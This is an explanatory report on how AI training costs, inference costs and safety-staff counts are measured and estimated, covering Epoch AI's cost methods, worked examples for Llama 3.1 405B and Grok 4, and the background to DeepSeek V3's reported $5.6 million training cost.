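# Published figures on AI training costs, inference costs and safety staff, and how far models can rely on them

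## What the three kinds of figure measure

Economists, forecasters and policy researchers who model AI development rely on three figures: what it costs to train an AI model, what it costs to run one, and how many people work on making AI safe. Training cost affects who can afford to build large models and how fast they can move to larger ones. Running cost affects what users will pay for AI labour and whether its sellers can make money. Researchers use the number of safety staff as a rough measure of the effort put into preventing harm. The companies that know the true figures, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seldom publish them in a form modellers can use. Most available numbers therefore come from stock-exchange filings, company papers, leaked documents or outsiders' calculations, and two numbers with the same label often measure different things.

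### Training, FLOP and chip-hours

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. A computer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make better predictions more likely. Tokens are mostly short words and fragments of longer ones, and they are also the usual unit of billing. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

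Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. For most language models, the total is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and companies, explains this formula in *Estimation*. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

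The work runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and one chip working for one hour is a chip-hour. The manufacturer's data sheet lists each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. No real job reaches that speed, because processors spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips (Epoch AI, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*). Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs.

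These pieces make up the standard formula, here in the form that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use:

**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the rule. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 4.17 million chip-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish it in just over 17 days. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $12.5 million.

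If utilisation was actually 20%, the same run would cost $25 million. An error like this is realistic because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for most kinds of training. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, their article gives 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and the chip in their calculation runs about one and a half times as fast with a more compact one. If a developer publishes chip-hours, neither utilisation nor peak speed is needed, because the cost is chip-hours times the price per chip-hour.

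### Four quantities called "training cost"

The $12.5 million is the cost of the final training run, the single computation that produces the released model. Before that run, developers use a great deal of compute on small trial runs, failed runs, training text generated by other models, and models that are never released. Research compute is all of this plus the final runs.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Denain and Wu found a much bigger gap at the three companies they examined, where final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues scaled up from the final run of one model, while Denain and Wu compared final runs with everything a company spent on research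 computing in a year, including basic research and abandoned models. Denain and Wu also measured dollars, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

The choice of boundary can reverse a trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its development as a whole likely used more. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, European Commission guidelines use another boundary, counting synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning towards a model's training compute, along with the main run.

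A company's total compute bill also includes inference for customers. None of these quantities includes salaries or the cost of acquiring data.

Then there is the purchase price of the hardware, which a company pays up front and which serves many jobs. To charge one run with its fair part, Cottier and colleagues work out an amortised cost, meaning the part of the purchase price that corresponds to the useful life the run takes up. They assume that chips lose value as better ones appear, and the formula charges about 32% of a chip's starting value for each year of chip time:

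**amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32**

Suppose each chip in the invented run is new and costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. The 4.17 million chip-hours equal 476 chip-years, and the amortised cost is about $6.1 million before electricity. That is about half the $12.5 million rental cost from the first formula, which multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates for real models were also about twice the amortised ones on average. They expect rental prices to overstate what the largest developers pay, because those developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. The amortised figure can understate the cost, because its formula leaves out the value chips lose while idle.

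| What "training cost" might mean | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Final training run, amortised cost | $6.1 million |
| Final training run, rental cost | $12.5 million |
| Research compute, if the final run is a fifth of it | $62.5 million |
| Whole compute bill, with $50 million of inference | $112.5 million |
| Purchase price of the 10,000 chips | $400 million |

The last row is 65 times the first, but both figures are correct. For real models, Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price at 10 to 100 times the amortised cost. They recommend amortised cost for studying the economics of AI over time and purchase price for judging how hard it is to enter the business. Whole sites have a similar gap between the cost of buying and the cost of operating. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

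### Price, average cost and marginal cost of inference

A model processes the user's input in one pass and then makes another pass for each token of its answer, as *Minions* (2025) describes. For each pass, the chip must load the model's parameters from memory. With few users, this loading takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore batch many users' requests so that one load serves them all. For most models and hardware, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only when the batch exceeds about a hundred requests.

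This is why a token has no single cost. A chip that rents for $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second across all its users has an average cost of 83 cents per million tokens. If demand halves at night and the chip keeps running, the average doubles to $1.67. The marginal cost, meaning what one more request adds, is close to nothing while the batch has room, then jumps when the provider has to rent another chip. A modeller needs the average cost to judge whether a company can survive, and the marginal cost to estimate how low a price could go in a quiet hour.

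The price is what the customer pays, and it can be well above either cost or below the average cost. Gross margin is the difference between revenue and the cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue. At a price of $2.50 per million tokens and an average cost of 83 cents, the gross margin is 67%. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates the cost by multiplying the chip time per token by a rental rate of $2 an hour. For two Llama 3 models, which Meta lets other firms host, prices appeared to be less than twice the rental cost. Several firms compete to serve those models, but the sole seller of a model may be able to charge more.

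### Cost per token, per request and per completed task

Users buy answers, and the step from tokens to answers needs another formula. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, write the cost of a request as

**(input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)**

The prices are public, but the token counts are hard to estimate because many current models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill that reasoning as output. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens, so the length of the visible answer is almost no guide to the bill. When Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price produced the higher bill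 in 21.8% of comparisons. The revised version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), with twelve sets of tasks, raises this to 32%.

Chen and colleagues use "actual cost" to mean the listed price multiplied by the number of tokens, which is what the customer pays. It does not measure what the provider spent on chips and power. Anyone who treats their dollar figures as the cost of production is counting the provider's margin as an expense.

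A single average price per token can be badly wrong. Many providers charge less for cached input, which is text they processed earlier in the same session and kept in memory. An AI agent working on a long programming job rereads its own history at every step, so cached input can make up most of the tokens without making up most of the cost. In one set of coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), with the model at its lowest reasoning effort, cached input was 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

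The amount of text in a token also varies between model families, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that the tokenizer of one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced about twice as many input tokens from the same text as those of OpenAI's GPT models. At the same price per token, a user of that Qwen model would pay about twice as much to submit the same document.

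When attempts can fail, the useful figure is the cost per completed task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates this by dividing the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per success, so a model that costs 30 cents and always succeeds is cheaper. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true when a model makes the same mistake every time. It also leaves out the cost of checking which attempt was right, which for difficult work may take an hour of an expert's time.

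### Headcount, full-time equivalents and contractors

Official statistics offices have counted research staff for decades. The international standard for doing so, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), distinguishes headcount, which is the number of people, from full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount of work done by several people part-time. Ten researchers who each spend half their time on safety are a headcount of ten and five FTE.

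Contractors make headcounts harder to interpret. The manual separates a unit's own employees from external staff. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, takes its definition of research personnel from the manual. The definition includes external staff who are fully integrated into the work, and managers and clerks who directly serve the research, but not canteen or security staff. Eurostat notes that some countries still leave external staff out of their headcounts.

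AI companies follow no such standard when they describe their safety teams, and outsiders often have only a list of names to start from. The number of names on a paper can be a poor guide to FTE. Cottier and colleagues, when estimating staff costs, assumed for most models that each named contributor had given between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with 20% as the middle value. If everyone gave the same share, a hundred names could represent anywhere from five to eighty full-time people. For the 428 people whom Google listed simply as "Contributors" to its Gemini Ultra model, they assumed about 1% each, and thought that even this might be too high.

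Safety staff are also hard to count because people disagree about what safety work is, a problem that research statistics mostly avoid. One source may include only researchers who study whether advanced models will follow their developers' intentions. Another may add the engineers who build filters against misuse, the testers who attack models before release, or the policy team. A count is close to useless for comparing companies without a definition of who it includes.

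### Four grades of source

The strongest kind of figure comes from audited accounts, which are financial statements that an independent accountant has checked. Companies that sell shares to the public must publish these, and false statements carry legal penalties. But accountants check the categories that accounting rules require, which do not include the cost of a final training run. Even a relevant figure can be incomplete. Denain and Wu warn that the research compute figure of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, covers fees for outside computing services but leaves out research hardware the company owns.

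The next kind of figure is a company's own statement, in a technical paper, a blog post or an interview. The company knows the true figure but also chooses what to count, so an accurate number can cover only the cheapest part of the work.

A leak is a figure from internal or investor documents that reached the public through journalists. Leaks often contain details that no official document has, but they tend to lack footnotes and sometimes include forecasts. Epoch AI used a set of leaked documents for OpenAI's spending in 2024, and cautioned that they dated from September and so relied on projections for the last quarter. It also could not tell how OpenAI separated "training" from "research".

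Outside estimates are generally the weakest kind of figure, and by far the most common for training runs. Their quality depends on how much the developer disclosed. Epoch AI labels the entries in its model database "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning they could be off by a factor of up to 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Some entries are based on how much compute other models needed to match the model's test scores. Epoch AI tells users to drop those entries when studying how compute affects test scores, since the reasoning would otherwise be circular.

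The grades rank figures by who vouches for them, so a high grade doesn't mean a figure suits a particular question. Someone modelling final training runs may find a careful outside estimate of one run more useful than an audited total for research spending.

### Why the errors multiply

The training formula contains only multiplication and division, so an error in any part scales the whole answer. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost, whether the run cost $1 million or $1 billion. In a sum, a million-dollar error in the electricity bill would change the total by only a million dollars. Inference costs and staff counts are also products; a staff count, for instance, can be the number of names times the share of a full-time job. "Plus or minus" is the wrong way to describe errors like these, because an estimate can easily be 200% too high, but a real cost can't be 200% below its estimate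 without being negative.

A factor-of-*k* interval avoids this. It is a 90% range from the central estimate divided by *k* to the central estimate multiplied by *k*. If the $12.5 million run is uncertain by a factor of two, the interval is $6.25 million to $25 million, and the true cost should fall outside it one time in ten. When an estimate combines several uncertain inputs, its interval is wider than the interval for any one input. If the errors are independent, though, it is narrower than the range produced by multiplying all the worst cases together.

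Engineers who study rare equipment failures have long used the same method, which they call an "error factor". *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA guide by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives an example with a central value of 50 and a factor of 3, which produces a range from 16.7 to 150. The central value is the median, with half the probability on each side. The mean is 62.5 because the long upper tail pulls it up. At a factor of 9, the mean rises to 122 while the median stays at 50. A modeller adding up many uncertain costs needs to use the means, because adding the medians gives a total that is too low.

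It also matters which range a source has published. Denain and Wu's $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour is an 80% range, running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. On their assumption about the shape of the distribution, the 90% range would be about $1.36 to $3.31. The larger danger is that people make their ranges too narrow. Britton and colleagues warn that experts who are asked for a 90% range tend to give one that contains the true value only about half the time. If that is true of an estimate quoted as good to within a factor of two, the factor for a real 90% range is more than five.

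## Epoch AI's estimates of what training runs cost

People who need the cost of a specific model's final training run often use a figure from Epoch AI. Many take it from the 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University, and others from Epoch AI's online database or the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). These sources can give very different costs for the same model, usually because they are based on different prices for an hour of chip time.

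Cottier and colleagues began with 796 notable models and selected those released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten most compute-intensive at the time. The revised version of the study covers 41 of these models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the first version, gives a count of up to 45. To price the hardware, Cottier and colleagues collected 142 prices (52 purchase and 90 rental) for 24 types of chip, or about six prices per type over eight years.

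### Amortised hardware plus electricity

For the amortised method, which they prefer, Cottier and colleagues first work out what the hardware cost to buy. They start with the price of the bare chip and multiply it by 1.54 to 1.69, depending on the chip, to cover the server's ordinary processors, memory and wiring. They got these multipliers by comparing Nvidia's server and chip prices. Where they had no server price, they used 1.64.

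One estimate, based on an Nvidia reference design, put the network connecting the servers at 19% of the cost of a whole cluster. Servers make up the other 81%, so the total is the server cost multiplied by 100/81, or about 1.23, which gives the study's "23% overhead" for networking.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar was improving. After one year a chip keeps 72% of its value (10^−0.14). Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, sold for about $15,000 in 2020. Adding its share of the server brings the cost to $24,900, and adding the network brings it to about $30,600. If training starts a year later, that value has fallen to about $22,200. Charging 32% of the $22,200 for each year of chip time gives a cost of about 82 cents per chip-hour.

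The estimates are only moderately sensitive to the depreciation rate. With faster depreciation, a chip is worth less when training starts, but the run uses up a larger share of the remaining value, which partly offsets the drop. Lowering the rate to 0.10 reduced the estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Epoch AI also had to guess most dates. It assumed that buyers received their GPUs 90 days after a chip went on sale, and that training runs of unreported length lasted 33 days, the median of the known lengths. Using other reasonable dates changed the cost estimates by between −4% and +10%.

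Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the average share of that power it draws, an allowance for cooling, and the average industrial electricity price. They assume that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power. The total leaves out the data centre building and interest on loans.

Google rents out its chips, called TPUs, but doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues needed a different approach. They made a low and a high estimate of what each chip costs Google. The low estimate is the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia H100, adjusted for the TPU's speed and date, and leaves out the cost of designing the chip. The high estimate is the price of a GPU with similar performance, which includes Nvidia's profit. The two estimates for the fourth-generation TPU were $2,203 and $12,119. The study uses their geometric mean (the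 square root of their product), which is about $5,200. The high estimate is 5.5 times the low one, so an amortised cost for a Google model is much less certain than one for a model trained on GPUs.

### Cloud rental

With the rental method, the cloud company's hourly price already includes electricity and networking, and the difficulty is choosing a price. Cottier and colleagues picked the provider a developer most likely used, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and looked for the price closest to the date when the developer would have secured the chips. They used the rate for three-year commitments. No training run lasts that long, but cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public list, and they judged the three-year rate closest to what developers really pay. Where their data lacked the right chip or date, they used a similar one.

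Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) bases its cost estimates, produced with Epoch AI, on rental prices. It estimates that GPT-4 cost $79 million to train, adjusted for inflation. Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware purchase cost of $800 million. The rental estimate is about twice the amortised one, in line with the average ratio.

But individual models vary widely around that average. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the amortised estimate is $30 million and the AI Index figure is $192 million, more than six times as much. Google pays production cost for its TPUs, while the rental price is what it charges outside customers. Halving a rental estimate to get an amortised one would be about right for GPT-4, but the result would be about three times too high for Gemini Ultra.

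Mixing the two methods also distorts trends. The AI Index puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, at $170 million, based on rental prices. Comparing that with the $40 million figure for GPT-4 makes costs seem to have more than quadrupled in about 16 months. Using rental prices for both models, costs roughly doubled.

### Full development cost, including staff

Cottier and colleagues applied a broader method to GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, which was Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. This method adds the cost of the compute for experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning, and the pay of the researchers and engineers.

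The estimate that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, rests on little evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of the main run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than the largest run. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, about 63% of the compute was used for smaller models. Epoch AI later found that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

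Epoch AI estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of full-time equivalent staff, estimated from the names on the model's paper, by the length of the project and annual pay. Its median estimate of annual pay was $330,000, including company shares, with a 90% range of $210,000 to $690,000. It took pay data for Google software engineers from one website and for AI companies as a whole from another, then applied the result to every developer. Epoch AI warns that this pay estimate may be especially unreliable for OpenAI in its early years, when the company's shares were hard to value.

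The study therefore has two sets of cost shares:

| Share of cost | Final run, average | Whole development, four models |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | – |
| Rest of the server | 29% | – |
| Network | 17% | – |
| All hardware | 90% | 47–64% |
| Electricity | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff | not counted | 29–49% |

The staff share of the cost depends heavily on the value of employees' equity. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because its hardware was cheap for Google and partly because its paper named 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

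For GPT-4, the hardware cost over the whole development comes to $90 million, before staff and electricity. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that training the model cost more than $100 million. That fits the full development cost well, and Altman may have meant that cost, so his statement is not evidence that the $40 million estimate for the final run is too low.

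### How wrong the estimates could be

To measure the uncertainty, Cottier and colleagues drew random values for each input and recalculated the cost many times. The 90% range for the amortised cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. Most of this uncertainty comes from chip-hours and the price of the chip. For GPT-4, the GPU range gives a cost of $12 million to $160 million, and the rental estimate is well within it.

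The range for GPT-4 should probably be wider still. Cottier and colleagues calculated one range for all models trained on GPUs, including those whose developers published their chip-hours. OpenAI published none for GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimated the model's compute from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI gives the entry its lowest confidence grade, "Speculative".

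Cottier and colleagues could compare their results with known costs for only two models, both from 2022. BLOOM's final run took 1.16 million A100-hours, which they priced at $2 million to rent or about $0.8 million amortised. The project had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If the run also took 37% of the money, it cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates. OPT-175B trained for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost about $2,500 an hour according to Meta's log, for a total of $1.98 million. The rental estimate was 25% below this and the amortised estimate was 65% below. The lower amortised estimate is to be expected, because an hourly charge is a kind of rental price.

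These comparisons are reassuring about the prices. But both developers had disclosed how long they trained and on what hardware, so the comparisons don't test the hardest part of the work, which is guessing the chip-hours of a company that hasn't published them.

### A worked example with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reported in its Llama 3.1 documentation that training the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

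The figure of 30.8 million chip-hours is plausible. Stanford HAI gives roughly 15 trillion training tokens for Llama models of this generation, so the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At an H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 30.8 million chip-hours would yield 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Utilisation was therefore about 33%, which is normal for a large run.

At $2 an hour, the run costs $61.6 million, and at $3 it costs $92.4 million. The AI Index figure of $170 million works out to $5.52 an hour if Epoch AI used the same number of chip-hours. The gap is most likely because the rental method used a large cloud company's price from when the H100 was new. Meta trained the model on its own chips, so it didn't pay that price.

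A later comparison from Epoch AI points to a much lower cost for Llama 3. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports that Epoch AI put the cost of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at nine times that of Llama 3. If "Llama 3" means the 405B version, that model cost about $54 million.

| How to price 30.8 million chip-hours | Per chip-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
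| Amortised, new chips at an assumed $40,000 each, without electricity | $1.47 | $45 million |
| Implied by Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4 | $1.77 | $54 million |
| Rental at $2 | $2.00 | $62 million |
| Rental at $3 | $3.00 | $92 million |
| AI Index 2025 | $5.52 | $170 million |

The highest total is almost four times the lowest, even though the run's chip-hours are public. A modeller who wants Meta's own cost should use a figure near the top of the table. The AI Index figure is closer to what an outsider would have paid to rent the same chip-hours from a large cloud company at the time.

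### How fast costs have grown

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any single model, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The first version of the study reported the same rate, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Using rental prices instead, they found 2.5-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.1.

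The estimated growth rate depends more on which models are included than on which price is used. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, their estimate rose to about threefold a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It found costs grew about 3.1-fold a year for all of them, but only 1.6-fold for large systems since September 2015.

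Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. Its other figures imply a similar rate. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which together imply that costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The 2.4-fold rate covers leading models of all kinds since 2016, including game-playing systems and image generators, which probably explains much of the difference.

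Both rates remain in use. Epoch AI's database page, *Data on AI Models*, still gave growth of 2.4 times a year in September 2025. Over three years, costs would rise 14-fold at the lower rate and 43-fold at the higher one, so forecasters should state which models their growth rate comes from.

### What the database contains in 2026

The database had over 3,000 models by September 2025, but only some of them have a cost estimate, and the share is small among recent models. The 2025 AI Index counted 61 notable models from 2024, but its charts name only four from that year with a cost (Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4 340B). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025, but its research and development chapter no longer has a section on training costs.

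The main reason is that companies disclose less. According to the 2026 report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The remaining cost data is therefore unrepresentative. It is best for open models and models several years old, and worst for the expensive closed models that forecasters most want to know about.

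Old estimates also stay in circulation. Our World in Data's widely used chart *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* still showed the June 2024 figures in September 2025.

For some closed models, Epoch AI has had to estimate compute from cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI used this to estimate the compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A researcher who divides that model's cost by its estimated compute will only recover the price per FLOP that Epoch AI assumed.

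Grok 4 is the most expensive training run with a detailed estimate, which Epoch AI puts at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The estimate uses a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A separate calculation from depreciation and electricity also gives $490 million, so the old rule that rental costs are twice the amortised costs does not hold here.

Both methods start from the same chip-hours, so their agreement is weak evidence that $490 million is right. Epoch AI derived the chip-hours from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. The chip-hours are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for the same run. Doing that much computation in 246 million chip-hours would require 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%, unless xAI did part of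 the training in a faster number format. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 351 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour.

### Billion-dollar runs by 2027

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They took GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and applied 2.4-fold annual growth, which gives $1.1 billion. The low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate give about $560 million and $2.3 billion, without allowing for error in the GPT-4 figure.

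Grok 4 roughly fit the same trend, which reaches about $460 million at the end of 2025. After that, the highest publicly recorded cost stopped rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That implies a cost of about $400 million, compared with about $740 million on the trend. On this evidence, the projection looks too high by a factor of about two, which is well within the method's error.

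Some company statements pointed to faster growth. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that training runs costing around $1 billion were already underway. No model in the public data has been matched to that claim, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following year, cost a small fraction of that to train.

A shortage of chips can't explain why no billion-dollar training run has appeared. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, it could do $1 billion of training in two weeks. Developers may have found better uses for the compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to improve their methods before committing to a long run. It adds that Grok 4 used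 more pretraining data than any other model of its time without being much better than smaller rivals.

A company may also have already spent more than $1 billion on a training run without disclosing enough for anyone to notice. Even Grok 4 may have passed that mark, depending on the price assumed per chip-hour. Its 246 million chip-hours would cost $1.36 billion at $5.52 an hour, the price implied by the AI Index figure for Llama.

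## DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. The figure is the rental cost of the final training run, and outside checks support it. In January 2025 many journalists and investors mistook it for the cost of developing a leading AI model, which is much higher.

### The calculation

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

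| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

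Right after giving the total, DeepSeek says the figure leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The total also leaves out salaries, data and any time the chips sat idle.

The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, probably cover only the final attempt. Developers usually try several settings and keep the best result. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model with 32 billion parameters, describes testing four settings for a single post-training step, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those tests took about 37,000 chip-hours, more than seven times DeepSeek's total for the whole stage. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, and the 5,000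 chip-hours can hardly have included training that model.

### Checking the chip-hours

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. The usual rule puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That averages 327 trillion operations per second per chip over all 2.788 million chip-hours, or 343 trillion over the pretraining hours alone, which better match the 14.8 trillion tokens.

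An H800 can reach 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so utilisation was about 35%, which is normal. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Measured against that higher peak, utilisation was about 17%. Epoch AI calculated 23% by assuming a slower version of the H800, and thought the main puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It attributes this to V3's experts sitting on different chips, which must constantly send each other data. Without DeepSeek's measures to speed this up, just one part of the traffic could have taken 11 days.

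DeepSeek later published measurements that closely fit the original figure. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours. But Zhao and colleagues work at DeepSeek, so comparing the two figures would expose a careless mistake, not a deliberate one.

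Evidence from outside the company also fits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, but priced them at $2.9 million because it assumed a much cheaper chip-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists chip-hours for several open models, including some from other developers. Dividing each model's FLOP by its chip time gives similar speeds. All four models below used chips with the same peak speed.

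| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Operations per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (pretraining) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 343 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.8 million | 329 trillion |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 292 trillion |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.38 million | 236 trillion |

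V3 needed about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours because it uses about an eleventh as many parameters for each token. DeepSeek therefore got about as much computation from each chip-hour as Meta did.

DeepSeek released V3's model files, so anyone can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only from the company's own report. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many GPU hours as it reported, the two reported figures would still be consistent with each other. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size and found no evidence of underreporting.

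### January 2025

The figure was public for a month before it moved markets. The programmer Simon Willison noticed it in December and pointed out that training Llama 3.1 405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours. He concluded that a developer could now train a leading model for less than $6 million, which is fair if "train" means only the final training run.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model based on V3 that reasons at length before it answers. A week later, DeepSeek's free assistant passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors around the world sold technology shares. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters, in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, that Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% that day, the largest one-day loss of market value for any Wall Street stock. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and Vistra, a power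 company that investors had expected to profit from data centres, fell 28.3%.

The Reuters report correctly attributed the "less than $6 million" figure to V3. It also mentioned DeepSeek's statement that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1, so the training figure was only one of several possible reasons for the fall. It quoted Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, who thought DeepSeek's success could mean less demand for chips. Chip demand would drop only if total computing fell, and the cost of one final training run is very weak evidence of that. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, expected people to use AI more as it became cheaper.

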